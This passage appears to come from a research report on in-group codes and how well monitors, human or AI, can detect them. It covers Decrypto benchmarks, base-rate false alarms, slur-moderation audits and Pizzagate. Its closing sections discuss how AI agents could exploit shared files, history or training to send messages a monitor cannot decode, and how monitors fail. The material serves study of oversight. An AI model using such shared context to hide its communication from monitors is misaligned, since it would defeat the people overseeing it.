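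If a model did equally well on old and new misspellings but much worse on new words of the "accountant" kind than on old ones, the taxonomy would be helping it reason about form, while it recalled the arbitrary meanings from memory. If it did well on both kinds of new word, it could probably infer even arbitrary meanings from context. Carpenter and colleagues replaced opioid slang with Pokémon names, which is an easy substitute for such a test. The models missed about four in ten of the opioid tweets, but a monitor searching for a new code doesn't need to catch every use. If it missed each use independently at that rate, it would miss five out of five only about 1% of the time. In practice the misses will cluster, because a careful group will avoid giving clues in any of its messages.

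A dated test would contain only codes that some outsider eventually noticed, so it would probably overestimate how many a monitor can find. Former members of a group could help by labelling old messages whose codes never became public. Researchers could also ask people to invent codes and use them in ordinary conversation, then count how many the monitor missed.

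## What can an eavesdropper learn when the key is private?

In the word game Decrypto, two partners share four secret words and give each other clues in public while an opponent tries to work out what the clues refer to. The game is a convenient model of a private key because researchers know exactly what the partners share, what the opponent has seen and whether each guess is right, which they rarely know about a code they find on a forum. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a three-player version of the game into a test for language models.

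### One turn of Decrypto

Alice and Bob are partners, and Eve is the eavesdropper. Suppose Alice and Bob's keywords are (1) star, (2) jazz, (3) thunder and (4) plane. A turn then goes like this:

1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives a public hint for each digit, in order: "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve each guess the code.
4. The game reveals the code and both guesses.

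Bob can see the keywords, so he matches "bass" to jazz, "Zeus" to thunder and "takeoff" to plane. Eve has only the three hints and nothing to compare them with. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes, so her first guess has about a 4% chance of being right.

Once the game reveals the code, Eve knows that the second keyword is related to "bass", the third to "Zeus" and the fourth to "takeoff". If "pilot" is a hint in the next turn, she will probably connect it with "takeoff" and guess 4. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand but that don't resemble the earlier ones. For the code 4-1-3, Lupu and colleagues suggest "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". A geometric plane has two dimensions, users of the programming site GitHub can "star" or "clone" a project, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". If Eve remembers "bass", she might well put the rock band under 2.

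Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints have to refer to a keyword's meaning and rely on public knowledge. She can use a song that Eve could have heard of, but not a joke from a holiday with Bob.

### Updating beliefs about the keywords

The benchmark has 680 possible keywords, which make about 8.8 billion different sets of four. That is about 33 bits of uncertainty, meaning that Eve would need about 33 yes-or-no questions, each halving the possible sets, to identify the right one. She also has to learn which keyword has which number. There are 24 ways to number four words, which adds 4.6 bits, for a total of 37.6.

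Bayes' rule describes how she should revise her beliefs as the hints arrive:

P(K | hints) ∝ P(K) × P(h₁ | K, c₁) × P(h₂ | K, c₂) × …

K is a possible numbered list of keywords, h₁ is the set of hints in the first turn, and c₁ is the code for that turn, which Eve has since learned. Each new factor is the probability that Alice would have given that turn's hints if K were the true list. Eve therefore gives more probability to lists that make Alice's hints more likely.

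Suppose Eve is considering only three words for keyword 3. The bracketed figures in the table are invented chances that Alice would pick the hint if that word were the keyword. The other figures show how likely Eve then thinks each word is.

| | Thunder | Greece | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hints | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After "Zeus" | 44% (2%) | 44% (2%) | 11% (0.5%) |
| After "AC/DC" | 50% (1%) | 0.5% (0.01%) | 50% (4%) |
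| After "applause" | 95% (1%) | under 0.1% (0.05%) | 5% (0.05%) |

"AC/DC" almost rules out Greece but leaves thunder and electricity equally likely, because the band is named after two kinds of electric current. "Applause" then identifies thunder, since people talk about thunderous applause.

Eve can intercept a message before she has settled on a keyword. After two hints she can't choose between thunder and electricity, but if the next hint is "storm", either one would lead her to guess 3. Formally, she scores each possible code by adding up over all the lists she still considers possible:

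P(c | h) ∝ P(c) × Σ P(K | earlier hints) × P(h | K, c)

A monitor could likewise work out that two odd phrases refer to the same thing without ever learning what the thing is.

The difficult part is estimating the figures in brackets, because Alice is choosing hints that Eve will misread. Lupu and colleagues work out how Bob should allow for this. In simplified notation, his belief in a code is

P(c | h) ∝ F^a × (1 − E)^b

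F is the chance that someone who knew the keywords and took the hints at face value would choose this code, and E is the chance that Eve would guess it. The exponent a is larger the more Alice cares about Bob understanding, and b is larger the more she cares about Eve failing. For example, "fusion" could be a hint for "star", because stars run on nuclear fusion, or for "jazz", because of jazz fusion. If Alice has already used "bass" for "jazz", Eve could easily connect "fusion" with "bass", so Alice would probably avoid using "fusion" for "jazz" too. Bob should therefore lean towards "star".

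### How many hints are enough?

In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how much of a coded message an eavesdropper needs before only one key fits it. His answer, called the unicity distance, is

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits, and D is the redundancy of each symbol, or how predictable the language's patterns make it. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so H(K) is about 88.4 bits. A letter could carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely and independent, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, so D is about 3.2 bits. The unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. With a much shorter message, several keys would produce readable English, and even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could not tell which was right.

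The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long Alice and Bob can keep their keywords secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each hint gives Eve 3 bits, which cuts the possibilities for its keyword to an eighth. With three hints per turn, Eve gets 9 bits a turn and needs 37.6 / 9, or about 4.2 turns. The table compares this with a more careful Alice, whose hints give away about 1.5 bits each, and with a version of the game that never reveals the codes.

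| | Codes revealed after each turn | Codes never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits per hint | 4.2 turns | 7.5 turns |
| About 1.5 bits per hint | 8.2 turns | never |

If the codes stay secret, Eve must also work out a new code each turn, which uses up 4.6 of the 9 bits. With the remaining 4.4 bits per turn, she would identify the set of four keywords in about 33 / 4.4 = 7.5 turns. But she would never learn which keyword has which number, because renumbering the keywords and changing every code to match would produce the same hints.

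Three of the careful Alice's hints together carry about 4.6 bits, just enough for Bob to pick one code out of 24. So if the game never reveals the codes, Eve learns nothing about the keywords, however long she listens. If it does reveal them, she needs slightly more than the game's eight turns to work out the keywords.

Real hints wouldn't be this regular. The second hint about a keyword often repeats part of what the first one revealed, so these figures probably overstate how well Eve does. Still, being told the answers helps her a great deal, and a monitor may never be told them.

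### Where real codes differ from the game

Eve could in principle write down all 680 keywords, but nobody has a list of everything that two friends might both remember. Bayes' rule can only shift belief among explanations the listener has already thought of, so a monitor that has no information about the couple's bad holiday in 2009 will assign its probability to other explanations. The rule about public knowledge also helps Eve. "Zeus" points to thunder for anyone who knows the myth, but no public knowledge links the toner in "the printer is out of toner" to auditors.

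Partners outside the game can also change their key. If Alice's hints are worth 3 bits each, she and Bob could agree on new keywords every three turns, and Eve would have to start over each time before she had enough evidence.

Most monitoring has no equivalent of the game's regular answers, though later events can sometimes stand in for them. If a monitor can read the visitors' log as well as the messages, it may notice that complaints about toner come just before auditors sign in. Shipping records or share trades could help in the same way. But if the plan never goes ahead, or happens somewhere the monitor can't see, the monitor has no event to compare with the messages.

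A monitor may also learn more about a code when a newcomer joins the group. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes a reference game in which a new person replaces the listener after six rounds. The speaker then goes back to longer descriptions until the new pair have settled on their own short ones. A monitor should therefore pay particular attention when somebody joins, though a careful group would explain its code where the monitor can't see.

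Even when only one key fits the evidence, a listener may not be able to find it, because the search may take too long. The unicity distance doesn't account for search time. Models have become quite good at searching for the keys to ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave five recent models ciphers along with their specifications. The best, Claude Mythos 5, broke 85.7% of the tasks in the first tier, but only 8.9% of those in the second tier at full strength. A cipher's specification gives the model a definite set of keys to search, but private memories have no specification.

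### How well do models intercept people's hints?

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which human pairs played against a fixed Eve, Llama 3.1-70B. They then replayed the people's hints with other models as Eve. They also tried two simple programs, one using Word2Vec and the other GloVe. Both systems represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The programs don't guess keywords. They average the lists for each digit's earlier hints, then choose the code that puts the new hints closest to those averages.

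The table gives the average number of intercepts over the ten games. A game ends at the second intercept, so the maximum is 20. The last column divides the intercepts by the number of turns played.

| Eve | Intercepts | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.3 | 9% |
| Word2Vec | 8 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.3 | 12% |
| GloVe | 9 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 14 | 22% |
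| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 24% |

Blind guessing would succeed on 4% to 6% of turns, with the odds rising during a game because codes can't repeat. DeepSeek-R1 did at least four times as well as chance, but it still misread three turns in four. The two models that reason at length before answering did clearly better than the word-embedding programs, and the older models did about as well as those programs.

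With only ten games, luck can affect the results a lot. Llama 3.1-70B had 12 intercepts in the original games but averaged only 8.3 when Lupu and colleagues replayed them. They also didn't test any people as Eve, so nobody knows whether 15 is good by human standards. The best models in this table beat the word-embedding programs, so their summary that models lag behind both humans and those programs fits the other two roles better.

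When the models replaced Bob, they could see the keywords but still often misunderstood the human Alice. The human partners had guessed wrong 11 times in the ten games. Claude 3.7 came close, averaging 12.7 wrong guesses, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18.7, although it had been the best Eve. A monitor that obtained a pair's key might therefore still misread many of their messages.

Models were also poor at judging what Eve could know. Lupu and colleagues asked several of them, playing Alice, to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. All except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the right code on nearly every turn, but she found it on only about 52% of turns. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random. They seem to have relied on the keywords, and telling them explicitly that Eve couldn't see these didn't help. This is mildly reassuring about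 the risk of models hiding messages from a monitor, since a sender who can't tell what the monitor knows will struggle to choose hints that get past it.

In another experiment, the models played Eve and guessed the keywords. After seeing the right answer, they had to state what they had previously thought it was. Most correctly answered that they hadn't known the real keywords, but none reproduced its earlier guess more than 10% of the time. An operator who may later need to know what a monitor suspected should save its answers at the time, because it may give a different answer when asked afterwards.

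There seem to be no published Decrypto scores for the strongest models of 2026. The ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still concludes that models trail humans and word embeddings on important measures, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 2025 findings. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, in a clue game where teammates share stories, but it doesn't include the missing Decrypto scores.

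Current models would probably intercept more of the human pairs' hints than DeepSeek-R1 did, given how well some of them handle new Chinese riddles. On the first turn, though, even a perfect reasoner playing Eve would be right only once in 24 tries, because the hints don't contain the information needed to do better.

### Partners who make the same associations

The word-embedding programs can also play Alice and Bob. Alice's program chooses each hint at random from the K words closest in meaning to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. Bob's program matches each hint to the nearest keyword.

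If Alice's and Bob's programs use the same embedding, Bob's program never makes a mistake, even though raising K makes the hints more obscure and therefore harder for Eve to intercept. If Alice's program uses GloVe and Bob's uses Word2Vec, they cooperate well when K is small, but most games end in miscommunication once K is above 128.

For example, "oil" is the 50th closest word to "fire" in GloVe, among the 5,696 nouns that the programs can use as hints, but it isn't even in the top 1,000 in Word2Vec. A GloVe partner would match "oil" to "fire", while a Word2Vec partner would probably match it to something else. Both programs also lost all ten games when they played Bob with a human Alice.

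The partners in these games share a list of keywords and a particular way of connecting words, and Eve has neither. Their way of connecting words comes from the text used to train the embedding, and it can protect their messages even though nobody agreed on it as a code. People who grew up together or trained in the same profession probably have a weaker version of this advantage.

Lupu and colleagues found that language models cooperated no better with copies of themselves than with other models, although copies might be expected to share private associations. The models may have chosen hints that anyone would understand instead of relying on those associations. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches could also share the associations, which would remove much of the agents' advantage over it.

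### Earlier results from a Chinese version

Xu and colleagues built two tasks from about 288,000 clues given in some 12,000 games of an online version of Decrypto. In the insider task, a model gets the four hidden words and chooses the one that a clue refers to. In the outsider task, it gets only the earlier clues for each word and chooses the group that the new clue belongs with. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

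| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| Best language model | 76.1% | 34.6% |
| Best word embedding | 56.2% | 31.4% |

People scored almost 46 points lower without the key, and as outsiders they were only 18 points above chance. The language models date from 2018 to 2020, and Xu and colleagues trained them on clues from other games. Larger models did slightly better as insiders, but size made almost no difference to outsiders. RoBERTa's large version beat its base version by 1.3 points with the key and 0.2 without it. The models' scores are far too old to indicate what a monitor could do now, but the human results still show how little the earlier clues reveal, even to a fluent speaker who knows the culture well.

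The outsider task is also slightly easier than Eve's job in one respect, because the model has to place only one clue correctly, while Eve needs all three for an intercept. Both know which earlier clues belong together.

### Listening in on people who share pictures

Researchers can use pictures to test models on longer conversations in which people develop private nicknames without trying to hide anything, as in Schober and Clark's experiment on overhearers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, used recordings of ten pairs of people. The recordings were made in 2001 but never published, so the models can't have seen them in training. One person described ten pictures of dogs or baskets in order, and the other picked them out from a set of 13. Each pair did this four times with dogs and four times with baskets.

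Seven vision-language models read the transcripts, looked at the 13 pictures and tried to reproduce the order, which the human partners had got entirely right. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never averaged above 43%. Wang and colleagues had no human overhearers for comparison. In Schober and Clark's study, which used different pictures, people who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth.

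Human overhearers improved as they heard more, but the models didn't consistently improve. Showing GPT-4o all four transcripts at once lowered its fourth-round score on baskets by almost 26 points. Telling it the right answers after each round made no significant difference. Some of GPT-4o's trouble came from following a long conversation rather than understanding the descriptions. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the part of the transcript about one picture at a time, its first-round score on dogs rose by almost 16 points, though the gain on baskets was too small to be sure of.

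Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*. Boyce and colleagues had taken their transcripts from a set of games with 12 abstract figures, played by groups of two to six people, and Tan, Prystawski and colleagues used ten of these games. Four open models read one description after another, each followed by the correct answer. The models' accuracy was only slightly above chance (8%) with no history, but reached about 80% with enough history from the same game.

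History from other groups' games raised the scores only to between 30% and 50%, so the models had learned something about that particular group's nicknames, beyond just getting used to the task. But accuracy was low again when Tan and colleagues removed every earlier description of the figure in question, so knowing a group's names for the other eleven figures helps little in working out its name for the twelfth.

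The arrangement of the pictures may explain why answers helped so much in Tan and colleagues' study but not in Wang and colleagues'. Tan and colleagues always showed the figures in the same places with the same letters, so a model that had seen "the skater" followed by "C" could answer "C" the next time without looking at the picture. Wang and colleagues shuffled the pictures between rounds and gave the answers for all ten at the end, so a model had to recognise each picture again. A monitor of text messages would be closer to the situation in Tan and colleagues' study if it learned what each phrase had referred to, but otherwise it would have only the transcript.

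Giving a model more background can also make it too ready to assume that two people understand each other. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), models read conversations in which one person guides another along a route, and judged whether the two meant the same thing. The two people have slightly different maps. For example, the guide's map may show two parked vans and the other person's only one, so when the guide mentions "the parked van", they can believe they agree while thinking of different vans.

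From the dialogue alone, the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised 59% of the cases in which the pair agreed and 68% of those in which they didn't. Adding both maps raised the first figure to 82% but lowered the second to 52%. Written descriptions of the maps had almost the same effect as the images, while blank images made the model much less likely to report agreement. The model seems to have confused landmarks that both people could see with landmarks that both had in mind. The models tested were small, and some showed the effect less clearly. A monitor with the same tendency might wrongly conclude that an ambiguous remark between two colleagues was about a news story because both had read it.

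## How often will a monitor see a code that is not there?

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are coded. It catches 80% of the coded messages and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. That makes 80 true flags and 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false ones, so only about one flag in 626 is right.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 false flags, so only 80 of 1,080 flags are correct, a precision of 7.4%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about eight in every 100,000 innocent messages.

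### Why test sets hide the problem

Precision depends on how common codes are as well as on the monitor. If p is the share of messages that are coded, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a monitor with 80% recall.

| Share of messages that are coded | Precision at a 5% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
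|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 7.4% |

In most tests of coded language, the share of coded messages is close to that in the top row. Half of Kruk and colleagues' 100 sentences contained a dog whistle, and 44.8% of Firoozfar and colleagues' posts contained a code. On those posts, GPT-5.4 with the taxonomy flagged 77.2% of the coded ones and 10.0% of the uncoded ones, a precision of about 86%. At the same rates, it would raise 77 true flags and almost 100,000 false ones on the million messages.

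Changes that look worthwhile in a balanced test can also look poor when codes are rare. Adding the taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate by 3.3 percentage points. On the million messages, adding it would catch 17 more coded messages but create about 33,000 more false flags. Example posts also led de Kock and colleagues' models to flag more ordinary words.

Researchers have a good reason to use balanced test sets. If one message in 10,000 is coded, they have to label about a million messages to find 100 coded ones. They can label fewer messages by measuring recall on a set with many coded messages and the false-alarm rate on a large sample of ordinary traffic, then combining the two rates with the formula.

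Models that detect hate speech can perform much worse on real traffic than on test datasets. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, which is 70 times the share of coded messages in the example. The models' average precision, the measure de Kock used for ranking words, was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on earlier academic datasets and 87.2% on tests built around known difficulties.

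Part of that drop occurs because the same model gets a lower average precision when hate is rarer. But the models also confused hate with ordinary rudeness, which was 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful remarks, or replies that might have been hateful but made no sense without the earlier tweet.

To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, people would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reviewing 1% would have caught only 20–40% of them in most of the languages and countries. The models were small or old. Current ones would probably rank the tweets better, but hateful tweets would still be rare.

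### False-alarm rates of current systems

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, measured false alarms for 33 AI supervision systems, which screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. They ran 24 of the systems on 300 ordinary, harmless prompts. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.0% to 20.3%, and 19 systems were below 1%.

These figures come from 300 prompts, which are too few to show that a system is accurate enough for rare codes. Even for a system with no false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate goes up to 1.3%, or 13,000 false flags per million messages. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless messages with no false alarms, and showing that it is below eight in 100,000 would take about 48,000. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, which would presumably cause most false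 alarms.

False-alarm rates were much higher when the researchers rewrote harmless requests using tricks people use to get around chatbots' safety rules, such as role-play, odd encodings or pictures made of letters. The median was 14.2% for general-purpose models and 50.4% for specialised detectors. Newer general-purpose models mostly had lower rates than their predecessors, with GPT-5.4 at 12.5% compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.2.

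None of these systems was looking for in-group codes, so the figures are only a rough guide. A request written in Base64 is much more suspicious than a teenager's slang. But a monitor that looks for hidden meanings can't clear a message just because its ordinary meaning is harmless.

### Why a wrong decoding is hard to correct

A wrong decoding of an in-group code can make perfect sense, whereas the wrong key to a cipher usually produces gibberish. "The printer is out of toner" could mean that the auditors have arrived, that the money is late or that somebody has talked to the police. If the next message doesn't fit, the interpreter can make it fit by giving another of its words a second meaning.

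Shannon's unicity distance is the amount of ciphertext needed to narrow the possible keys to one. Extra text helps do this when a cipher uses one rule throughout. It need not help here, because the interpreter's key gets longer with every word that might be coded.

Asking the speaker doesn't help much either, because nearly everyone would deny using a code, whether or not they were. Suppose 99% of innocent speakers would deny it, and 95% of guilty ones would too. A reviewer who starts with a 7.4% probability that a flag is right should lower it only to about 7.1% after a denial.

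A language model can make false positives worse by supplying a fluent explanation for them. GPT-4 invented a hand sign to explain "see Kyle", which was a coded message, and a model could just as easily invent an explanation for a message with no code in it.

People also see codes that are not there. In 2016, WikiLeaks published hacked emails belonging to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The emails often mentioned pizza, and some readers decided that the word was code for paedophilia, as *'Pizzagate' Shooter to Serve Four Years in Jail* (2017) recounts. Rumours spread that a child sex-trafficking ring was operating from Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington.

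On 4 December 2016, Edgar Maddison Welch drove there from North Carolina with three loaded guns. He carried a rifle and a revolver past customers and children, and fired the rifle several times into a locked door, according to *North Carolina Man Sentenced to Four-Year Prison Term For Armed Assault* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, 2017). When an employee came in carrying pizza dough, Welch turned towards them with the rifle. Nobody was hurt, which the judge put down to "sheer luck". She also spoke of the psychological damage he had caused (Gresko, *'Pizzagate' gunman in D.C. sentenced to four years in prison*, 2017).

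Hours after the shooting, Michael Flynn Jr., whose father was briefly national security adviser, tweeted that Pizzagate would remain a story until it was "proven to be false". *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory*, a study of how such stories develop, traces this one to an "inventive reading" of the emails. Its hypothesis is that the story settled quickly and then changed little, except when believers linked it to new people and events.

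### What would confirm a decoding?

Flynn put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nobody can prove that "pizza" has no secret meaning, so whoever proposes a decoding should say what evidence would count against it.

If "toner" means auditors, people should complain about toner shortly before auditors arrive and not at other times. Suppose auditors come on one working day in 20, and the monitor finds three complaints, each made the day before a visit. If the complaints had nothing to do with the visits, the chance of this would be 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000.

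That is not conclusive, because a monitor can compare a huge number of phrases with a huge number of events. If it tried 50,000 pairs with the same odds, we would expect about six to match this well by luck. So the investigator should write down the decoding first and test it on later messages. Three more matches would then be strong evidence of a connection, because the monitor would be testing only one pair.

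The connection between toner complaints and audits could still have an innocent cause. Staff may print a lot of documents before an audit and run out of toner. Somebody could check the printer. If people complain about toner when the cartridge is full, and auditors turn up the next day, the innocent explanation starts to look weak.

Insiders can also confirm a decoding by independently giving the same meaning. An investigator should question them separately, without showing them the monitor's answer, and include some innocent messages to see whether they find codes in those too. The students in Okatsu and colleagues' study decided on the reference readings together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Agreement between repeated runs of one model, which Kruk and colleagues used to filter their data, is weaker still.

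Even real insiders may disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection. The study is unrelated to de Kock and colleagues' *IYKYK*. Its 21 annotators labelled 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. Each annotator belonged to a group that the word they labelled has targeted.

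Agreement among insider annotators was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to posts that didn't make clear who was speaking or what they intended, and partly to the annotators' different personal histories. People who know each other should agree more about their own group's messages than these annotators did about strangers' posts. Still, disagreement among insiders doesn't prove that a decoding is wrong.

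### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs pose the same problem as some in-group codes, even though they aren't secret. Their meaning depends on facts about the speaker that the text may lack. One gay man can call another the f-word affectionately, but it's an attack when a stranger shouts it from a car. A monitor given only the word and a few others around it may wrongly classify affectionate use as hostile.

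In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) reused the same 300 posts to audit four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o), four systems built for moderation, and Perspective API. The task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority vote as the right answer. Some of the moderation systems can only flag or score a text, so a flag or a high score counted as "derogatory".

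Agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two uses.

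These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. The annotators barely agreed with each other, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard. The models are old, and WildGuard was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the short prompt first given to the models didn't mention this.

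The longer prompt told the models who was speaking and also gave definitions. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Google's Gemma 2, but fell for the other two models that received this prompt. Chance and Chang treat this as a test of whether definitions help, but some of the improvement may have come from telling the models who was speaking. A third prompt that said who was speaking but gave no definitions would show how much.

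ShieldGemma, another moderation system, got only an extra line saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall gain in the audit. But its estimate of the chance of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for posts with reclaimed language and 6 for derogatory posts. It had mostly become more lenient, so it would also miss more real abuse.

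A current model would probably make better use of hints such as a joke or a friendly reply. But if the post contains no hints, even a better model can't recover the speaker's identity from it. An operator could supply a profile or earlier messages, with some loss of privacy. Otherwise, the monitor has to guess. Perspective seems to have scored posts as if the speakers were outsiders. Chance and colleagues found that its scores matched the annotators' judgements better when the annotators imagined an author from outside the group, except for the b-word.

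### Is human review enough?

Many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only leads a person to read the message. At one minute per message, a reviewer could read the 1,080 messages flagged by the more accurate monitor in 18 hours and find 80 of the 100 coded ones, which would be worth the time if the coded messages might concern a planned attack. Reading all million messages would take almost 16,700 hours.

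Some schools make a similar argument for software that monitors what pupils write. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts from one such system, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. But officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member defended it as a "trade for the greater good".

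About one in three alerts was worth attention, far more than the 7.4% in the example. Signs of distress are presumably much more common among teenagers than secret codes are in ordinary traffic. The staff could also recognise a homework assignment.

A reviewer who reads a message in a private code lacks the key, just as the monitor does. In Okatsu and colleagues' study, students matched the reference reading for only about five messages in 100, even with 40 surrounding messages. Such a reviewer can't tell a false decoding from a true one and may accept the monitor's explanation. Adding a second monitor would help less than it would if the two made independent mistakes, because monitors that lack the same key tend to misread the same messages. If their mistakes were independent, and each wrongly flagged 5% of innocent messages, both would flag only 0.25% of them.

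A flag can also lead to an arrest. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents talk to her until the next day.

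Her joke wasn't in code, and her mother says the rest of the chat showed that it wasn't a threat. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". A company that sells a monitor can recommend gentle handling, but what happens after a flag depends on its customers and the law.

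The errors may also fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 5% of the million messages come from a group whose slang the monitor often misreads. It wrongly flags 1% of that group's innocent messages and 0.05% of everyone else's. That makes about 500 false flags for the group and 475 for everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but a group member's innocent message is 20 times as likely as anyone else's to be wrongly flagged.

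The numbers are invented, but the audit's results make the pattern plausible. The systems did worst on the n-word, so their mistakes would fall heavily on Black users. Operators should therefore measure false-alarm rates separately for groups whose speech is unusual, even if the overall rate looks fine.

Chance and Chang suggest automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and involving the affected communities in the rest. Involving them could work for slang or reclaimed slurs, since plenty of people know the usage and have no reason to hide it. It won't work for two people with a secret agreement, because the only people who could correct the monitor are the suspects. In that case, a flag might justify checking the visitors' log or the printer, but not punishing anyone.

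## Can AI agents make codes from context they share?

Two people can agree on a code in private without leaving a record. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and exchange messages while they work on a task, have fewer ways to do this, because most of what they could use as a key has passed through a prompt, a file or a message log. The company running them could keep a copy of all this, but a monitor often gets only the messages, without the prompts or files.

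### What two agents may both know

Suppose a company gives its buying agent and its accounts agent the same file on past suppliers. The buying agent writes, "This quote reminds me of the Rotterdam order." According to the file, the Rotterdam supplier forged its safety certificates, so the accounts agent takes the remark as a warning. A monitor that hasn't seen the file takes it as a comment about prices.

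Agents that work together for a long time also build a shared history. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, whose agents leave lessons, handoff notes and poems for later versions of themselves. A message that refers to one of these notes could puzzle anyone who hasn't read the note.

Agents built on the same model also share their training, so they may share word associations, as the Decrypto programs with the same embedding did. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that agents with similar designs and training can develop protocols that outsiders find hard to interpret.

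A monitor built on the same model would have those associations too, but it wouldn't have the supplier file or the old notes unless the operator provided them. A long-running agent may also have far more history than a monitor can reread with every message.

### A clue for some players and not others

*Beneath the Surface*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Washington, tests whether models can use shared context to reach some listeners and not others. Its main game, Visual Allusions, borrows its rules from the board game Dixit. Each round goes like this:

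1. One of four players, the storyteller, secretly chooses a picture card and gives a clue to it.
2. The other players each add a card of their own that fits the clue.
3. They see all four cards, shuffled, and vote for the one they think is the storyteller's.
4. The storyteller scores only if some of them are right and some are wrong.

The researchers called a clue obvious if everyone found the card, obscure if nobody did, and just right otherwise. The table shows the percentages for five of the seven models, from 100 games in which the players shared no special knowledge.

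| | Obvious | Just right | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 39.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 37.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8 | 26.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 24.3 | 0.9 |

For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered the clue "Too many heads of department", which is a pun but makes the card obvious.

A storyteller with no private link to any listener can't expect to succeed every time. If each of the three listeners independently had a 50% chance of finding the card, some but not all of them would find it in 1 − 0.5³ − 0.5³ = 75% of rounds. Any other probability would give a lower rate. GPT-5's 24% is far below 75%. The researchers didn't test people, so it isn't clear how much better a human storyteller would do with the same listeners.

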